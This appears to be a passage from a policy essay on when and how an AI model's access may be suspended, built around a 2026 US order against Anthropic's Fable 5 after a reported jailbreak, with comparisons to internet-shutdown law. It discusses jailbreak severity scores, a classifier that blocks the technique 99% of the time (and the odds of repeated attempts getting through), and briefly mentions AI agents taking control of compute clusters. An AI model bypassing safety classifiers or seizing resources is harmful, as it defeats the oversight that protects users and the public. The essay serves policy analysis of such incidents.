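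But the government could have addressed that worry by checking the list, leaving the 111 organisations connected and suspending only the additions it distrusted. It restored Mythos 5 in much this way on 26 June, by approving named organisations.

The directive may have slowed the repair. Until 26 June, it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, and some of them may have been among the people best able to fix the classifiers.

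A similar order would now affect more defenders. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic was expanding a programme that gives vetted security professionals its strongest models with fewer safeguards.

### What the 18 days bought

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique described in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. The company says that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. But if 1% of attempts got through at random, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

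When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws according to Anthropic's own tests. If Anthropic is right that the technique was harmless, blocking it has made almost nobody safer. If the technique was a sign of a much larger vulnerability, a filter trained on this one technique may not be enough.

The filter also has a lasting drawback, because it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says it will refine the classifier, but until then some programmers will get a weaker model for these requests.

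As part of the settlement, Anthropic also agreed to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels for reporting jailbreaks, and a programme for outside researchers to report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises that programme for accepting reports from anyone without a secrecy agreement, but notes that it is unpaid and covers only hacking.

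Anthropic could probably have repaired the classifier without suspending access. Fable 5 could already pass risky requests to a weaker model, so on Friday evening Anthropic could have started using Opus 4.8 for every request that involved looking for software flaws, then rerouted fewer requests as the new classifier improved. This would have annoyed security teams, but customers writing reports or designing websites would hardly have noticed.

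Officials could fairly argue that, for the first few days, they couldn't trust a hurried filter against a jailbreak whose reach they didn't understand. But at least part of the 18 days seems to have been spent negotiating what would count as a repair. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many experts say no company can provide. The government eventually accepted a filter that blocks one technique most of the time.

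The testing commitments didn't require the model to be offline either. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and describes the commitments as partly a continuation of that work. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's position at first was "we're not going to do anything", which the company's side denies. If the source is right, the suspension may have won commitments that requests alone would not have. That would make it a successful bargaining tool but would not show that taking the model offline prevented any attacks. A government that wins concessions this way also has a reason to prolong a suspension after the danger has passed.

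### How to grade a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe the jailbreak was. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it proposed four measures of severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The right-hand column of the table gives a rough estimate for Amazon's technique, based on the public descriptions.

| Measure | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
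|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do far more than with existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, on Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two and takes little skill | Probably high |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find or obtain the technique | Probably high, since it resembled ordinary debugging |

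The overall grade depends on how one combines these scores. Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 1 and the technique scores 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.45, which looks moderately serious, but the product is zero. Multiplying makes more sense here, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new doesn't become dangerous by being easy to use.

Capability gain, which measures how much an attacker depends on the jailbroken model, would have focused the June argument on the right question, though the two sides could still have disagreed about the score. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promised to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately, but it did not commit to suspending the model.

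In early July, Anthropic published a fuller draft of its jailbreak severity framework and asked for criticism. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) describes a scale from CJS-0, for purely informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had also proposed a rating system, modelled on the scores that security teams use for software flaws, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

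That system was still a proposal and would not bind a government. In August 2026, the White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AI companies therefore can't look up how serious a jailbreak must be for the government to order another suspension.

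## How narrow, how long and on whose authority

Most courts and human rights bodies that have considered when a government may cut off the internet apply a four-part test. The shutdown must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, be necessary (no milder measure would do) and be proportionate (the benefit justifies what people lose). The test exists to protect rights, but much of it also bears on whether a measure works.

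### The legal test

International law lets governments restrict freedom of expression for purposes such as national security or public order. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), applies the rules for such restrictions to network shutdowns. The law behind a shutdown has to be public and precise, so a vague reference to public order probably isn't enough. The government also has to prove that the shutdown meets the rules.

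The Supreme Court of India (2020) used a similar test in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a case about the shutdown in Kashmir. The petitioner said she had been unable to publish her newspaper for two months. The judgment discusses at length what counts as a milder alternative, because courts disagree about it. In the German version, an alternative counts only if it is as effective as the original measure. That can justify almost any shutdown, since a milder measure usually stops a little less harm. The Canadian version doesn't require equal effectiveness, which can rule out sensible measures because a slightly milder one nearly always exists.

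Indian courts have adopted parts of a compromise by the legal scholar David Bilchitz. A court lists the feasible alternatives and keeps those that achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". It then picks the best option overall, considering both effectiveness and the effect on rights.

The choice of version can decide whether a suspension passes the necessity stage. In the earlier phishing example, a targeted restriction stopped 80% of the harm at the service, and a suspension stopped all of it. Under the German version, the suspension passes because the restriction is less effective, and only the final balancing stage could rule it out. Under Bilchitz's version, the suspension would probably fail, because the restriction stops most of the harm with a tenth of the burden on innocent users.

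A shutdown could do more good than harm overall and still fail the legal test, for example by leaving one minority unable to speak or organise. According to OHCHR, a restriction must not impair the essence of a right, however large the benefit to everyone else.

India's government told the court that it lacked the technology to block only some internet services. The judges replied that accepting this argument would give the government "a free pass" to block everything every time. AI companies can make the same excuse. Anthropic cut off all its Fable 5 users in June 2026 because it could not check their nationality. To judge necessity fairly, a reviewer should therefore consider whether the provider or the government could reasonably have prepared a narrower measure before the emergency.

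### Whether a blanket shutdown is ever justified

OHCHR holds that blanket shutdowns can never be justified, but that cutting off a single communications service may be, only as a last resort in the most exceptional circumstances. A blanket shutdown affects everyone and stops people from warning one another or calling for help. OHCHR also notes that many shutdowns came before spikes in violence, but this is weaker evidence against them because officials cut networks where they expect trouble.

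Governments reply that some threats are too serious for an absolute rule. India argued in the Kashmir case that terrorists could use the internet, and the court saw "ample merit" in this. It called complete suspension drastic and allowed it only if necessary and unavoidable. Officials also defend shutdowns as small and short. Business Standard's *Govt apologises to SC over October 10 Delhi curbs, denies wilful defiance* (2026) reports that India's home secretary, Govind Mohan, called a shutdown in Delhi proportionate. It lasted 24 hours, covered a four-kilometre radius and left Wi-Fi and broadband working.

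The ban is easier to defend as a general rule than as a claim that no shutdown could ever be justified. A two-hour national cut could conceivably prevent a coordinated bombing, but a government with the power to order it would also decide which other cases qualify, and governments have a poor record of using that power. Civil society groups counted 931 shutdowns between 2016 and 2021. In 228 of them, about a quarter, the official justification is unknown, and in 138 nobody could identify the authority responsible.

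An absolute ban on suspending access makes less sense for AI models than for networks, because people can usually replace a model more easily. Withdrawing one model is more like cutting off a single communications service, which OHCHR accepts in rare cases.

### How India's safeguards have worked

India's rules are meant to combine speed with control. Normally only the top civil servant in the national or a state home ministry can suspend service. If there is no time to reach that person, a designated official can sign the order, but it lapses unless the top civil servant confirms it within 24 hours. A committee then reviews it within five working days.

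The Supreme Court added several requirements in 2020. The government must publish every order, no order may be indefinite, and the committee must review each one at least every seven working days. If a shutdown is likely to continue, officials must consider letting hospitals, government websites and limited banking services back online.

New rules in November 2024 incorporated much of this. They cap a suspension at 15 days and require a clearly defined area no larger than necessary, according to *Assessing legality of internet shutdown orders in India under the Telecom Act* by SFLC.in, a digital-rights legal group. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* notes that the review committees can set orders aside. But their members are all senior civil servants, so the government reviews its own orders.

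The 2020 judgment did not restore Kashmir's internet. The Wire's *SC judgment Kashmir internet shutdown* criticizes the court for not explaining why it could not strike down restrictions it found unreasonable. The region went 550 days without 4G mobile internet, according to Human Rights Watch's *India*, and more than a year of that came after the judgment.

Many state governments have also ignored the safeguards. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) cites 428 shutdowns recorded between 2020 and 2024, and says that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders. In 2025 and early 2026, SFLC.in found states citing laws that parliament had already replaced and justifying shutdowns with stock phrases about public peace. Assam suspended service across whole districts "until further orders".

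India's parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology found that neither the telecoms department nor the home ministry kept records of shutdowns ordered by the states. Without such records, a government can't find out whether its shutdowns prevented violence.

The shutdowns in Delhi in 2026 were narrower. In July, protesters at Jantar Mantar in central Delhi demanded the education minister's resignation over a leaked medical-school entrance exam. The home ministry cut mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of them. *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and Pervasive Surveillance* (Sinha, 2026) describes this as a change from district-wide blackouts to small zones around protests, and says that protesters responded by using Bluetooth messaging apps.

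Smaller zones spare more bystanders, but officials were still slow to explain the shutdowns. After one of the July shutdowns, The Wire's *Telecom companies confirm Delhi internet shutdown order, government yet to publish it* reported that it was unclear which public authority had ordered it. Internet Society's *Internet suspended in New Dehli NCT India 22 July 2026* (2026) lists another cut, lasting 12 hours overnight, for which the organization could find no public order.

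SFLC.in challenged the July orders in court. Its petition counted six orders in seven days, so a limit on the length of each one had little effect. SFLC.in withdrew the case after the minister resigned, the protest ended and service returned, according to The Pioneer's *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (2026). The judges never decided whether the orders were lawful. OHCHR had recommended that courts be able to rule on a shutdown after it ends, since otherwise a government can avoid a judgment by keeping each shutdown short.

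The October shutdown covered about seven times the area of the July zone. It began at 10 p.m. on 9 October, the same day the Supreme Court had told the government to lift a complete ban on certain services in Delhi. *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports on a petition asking the court to examine the shutdown. Responding to a contempt notice, Mohan apologised to the court, denied deliberately defying it and asked it to allow necessary shutdowns. Indian law seems to have made some shutdowns smaller and shorter, but it has done less to make officials justify them.

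India's closest parallel to an AI suspension is its 2026 action against Telegram, a messaging service. On 19 June, the Delhi High Court ruled that the government may switch off an entire platform. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, finds the ruling defensible on the wording of the law but criticises it for giving no principle that would limit this power. Under the earlier Kashmir judgment, the same law covers particular websites but not the internet as a whole. A platform with many millions of users falls somewhere between a single website and the whole internet, as a widely used AI model would.

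### Cutting mobile service to stop a bomb

The United States has a procedure with a much narrower aim. In July 2005, after suicide bombers attacked London's transport network, authorities in New York cut mobile service in several road tunnels without warning the phone companies, fearing that someone might set off a bomb by phone. The following year the federal government adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) to prevent such confusion. A shutdown under SOP 303 can cover a single tunnel or an entire metropolitan area.

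Under SOP 303, a state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security requests the shutdown. A federal coordination centre checks that the request is genuine, asks a series of questions to establish whether a shutdown is necessary, and notifies the phone companies. Different people therefore make the request and check it, and a similar process for restoring service is set in advance.

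The questions are secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for a copy of the procedure, but in 2015 a federal appeals court accepted the government's argument that disclosure could endanger lives, since bombers who knew the details might find a way to defeat a shutdown. The secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging whether the questions are any good.

No use of SOP 303 is well documented, so nobody outside government can say whether it works. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, the Associated Press reported that officials had shut down mobile service. Phone companies denied it, and the problem seems to have been too many people calling at once.

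A narrow procedure also does little if officials can bypass it. In August 2011, San Francisco's BART rail system switched off mobile service in some of its underground stations for about three hours to disrupt a protest over a police shooting. BART said crowded platforms would be dangerous, a legitimate concern. But because it controlled the equipment, it could cut off its passengers without anyone else agreeing that this was necessary.

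### Who may suspend an AI model

Several authorities can already take a hosted model offline, or force a provider to do so. Their powers differ greatly in speed.

| Authority | Power | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Withdraw its own model | Minutes to hours |
| US Commerce Department | Require a licence for foreign access to a named model | Hours, as in June 2026 |
| European Commission | Have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Probably weeks or longer |
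| Chinese regulators | Order a provider to suspend a public AI service | Unclear |
| A new US regulator, if Congress creates one | Block dangerous models | No power yet |

A provider's terms of service commonly let it cut off customers because of a security risk, a breach of its rules or a legal order. The provider doesn't need a court's permission to withdraw a model, and it can usually decide how much to explain.

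However, providers may have to report the emergency, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* compares the deadlines. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The agents at Hugging Face took under 13 hours to gain control of several clusters, so a regulator that waited for such a report would often be too late to stop a fast attack.

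The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. It also lets the Commission evaluate the model and hold talks in which the provider can offer binding commitments. This process suits a persistent fault in a model better than an attack already under way. To get a model taken offline the same day, the Commission would probably have to persuade the provider to act voluntarily.

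The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used export-control law. The Commerce Department can notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular transactions, which is much faster than making a public rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's commentary, describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

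Whether the law covers a running service is disputed. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that letting a foreigner use American software remotely had not generally counted as an export. A user in Toronto receives the model's answers, while the model stays on its provider's servers. Officials could reply that the answers are the dangerous part, because an attacker can use them to break into a bank without having a copy of the model. This is a good argument for giving the government power over hosted models, but it doesn't show that Congress has already done so.

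Export controls are poorly suited to a jailbreak because they sort users by nationality. The June order covered a nurse in Canada but not a criminal in Ohio. Courts are also less able than usual to correct a mistake, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, although people can still bring constitutional claims.

The US government has other ways to influence access. A June 2026 executive order created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They also mention reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Reviewing a model before release may prevent some emergencies, but withdrawing one that people already depend on needs its own rules.

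Congress may create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous AI models. By early December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals to do so, which the publication Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

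Evaluators who already knew a company's models could help find out quickly whether an alarm was real. But none of the three proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

China has done more to include AI in its general emergency planning. Its emergency law covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance for generative AI, issued in September 2025, sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Agreeing on these levels beforehand could help officials choose a response that matches the danger, which the US government and Anthropic could not do in June 2026.

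China's 2023 rules on public generative AI services let regulators order a suspension when a breach is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. They also require models to uphold "core socialist values". A regulator can therefore suspend a service for helping hackers or for giving politically unwelcome answers, and users may not be able to tell why.

### A false alarm and a hidden motive

The case for acting quickly and secretly is strongest in the first hours of an emergency. An attack may be over before a judge can read the evidence, and an open hearing could teach more people how to carry it out. The case for giving reasons and allowing a review becomes stronger as the days pass, because investigators learn more and the longer suspension does more harm to innocent users.

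A false alarm shows how much a review can be worth. In the earlier example, a warning with a 60% chance of being right made a one-week suspension worth −8. If those weekly figures stay the same, three weeks offline on the same evidence are worth −24. Now suppose that a review after the first week establishes whether the threat is real, and the model stays offline only if it is. Each of the remaining two weeks then has a net gain of 20 if the threat is real, and the model is back online if it isn't:

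N = −8 + 0.6 × (2 × 20) = +16

Even if the reviewers are wrong one time in ten, the result is still about +10. The suspension begins just as quickly in both cases, so the gain comes from lifting it when the alarm was false.

Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests a way to speed up such a review. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident. The developer would have to report the incident within 24 hours to a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency response, investigate, and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. Ortega bases the proposal on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

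If such a system had existed in June 2026, officials could have checked Amazon's finding against written claims about Fable 5's safeguards. But the definition is so broad that many minor jailbreaks would count as incidents. An incident could reasonably trigger an investigation, but suspending access automatically each time would be a serious mistake.

An authority with other motives is harder to guard against, because it may not want to learn that the alarm is false. Suppose a government wants to punish an AI company and hears about a minor flaw in its model. If the government can order a suspension without giving reasons, outsiders can't tell the order from one issued in a real emergency. Requiring reasons helps only if they are specific enough for experts to test. A government that cites only "national security" gives experts very little to test, but they can check a claim that the model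 helps people break into hospitals in ways that other models don't.

Officials can keep the details of a jailbreak secret while publishing the legal basis for the suspension order, the kind of harm they fear, the models affected and the date the order expires. Attackers would learn that a weakness exists, but they would learn that from the suspension anyway.

The provider also needs the secret details. In June, Anthropic had at least learned about the technique from Amazon, but another provider might have to fix a weakness that nobody has described to it.

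Companies also have motives that can distort their decisions. A provider may leave a dangerous model running because it earns money, or blame a suspension on attackers when the real cause is an embarrassing fault. The provider is still usually the right party to act in the first hour, since it can see its own traffic and needs nobody's permission. But someone outside the company should be able to order a suspension if the provider refuses, and should check the provider's reasons if it keeps customers offline for long.

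### End dates, restoration tests and published reviews

India's 24-hour rule suggests a reasonable compromise, in which one official can act immediately but the order lapses unless someone else confirms it. OHCHR would go further and require a court or another independent body to approve a shutdown beforehand. For an AI model under active attack, confirmation within a day is probably more realistic, as long as it comes from someone independent with access to technical advice.

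If a suspension has an end date, the authority has to show that the danger remains, rather than users having to persuade it that the danger has passed. An end date also lets users decide whether to postpone their work or move it to another model.

The drawback of announcing a date is that attackers can plan around it too. A provider could therefore announce when the order expires without promising that the model will be available again that day.

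Time limits on single orders are easy to evade, as the six orders in Delhi showed. A better rule would apply the limit to the total time offline and require new evidence for each renewal. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under India's 15-day cap officials would have needed a second order and had to say what they had learned since the first.

A restoration test states what must happen before the model returns. For a jailbreak, engineers might have to show that the reported technique no longer works and that outside testers could not revive it within, say, three days. The model should also return if investigators find the alarm was false. A less obvious reason to restore it is that an open-weight model has become equally useful for the attack.

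The test for lifting a suspension has to be one that a provider can pass. If officials demand a model that nobody can ever jailbreak, the suspension becomes a permanent ban. It is best to agree on the general form of the test before any emergency, because once one has begun, the provider has a reason to make the test easier and a government that wants concessions has a reason to make it harder.

Publishing a review of each suspension helps decision-makers learn from it. The review should report how likely the threat seemed at the time, whether it turned out to be real, what the suspects did after losing access and what other users lost. Because records are missing, officials in India still can't say which of the country's hundreds of internet shutdowns helped. Reviewers can leave out details that would help an attacker, or publish them once the repair is complete.

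Unexplained suspensions can also make later ones less effective. Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to frontier AI with GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to cut off service in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems at great expense, partly because they could not rely on American assurances. After the June 2026 order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

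Open-weight models are an obvious alternative for governments and businesses worried about losing access. If they put more money into such models, attackers will have better substitutes the next time a provider suspends a hosted one. Clear reasons and a reliable end date won't stop everyone from looking for an alternative, but they make the search less urgent.
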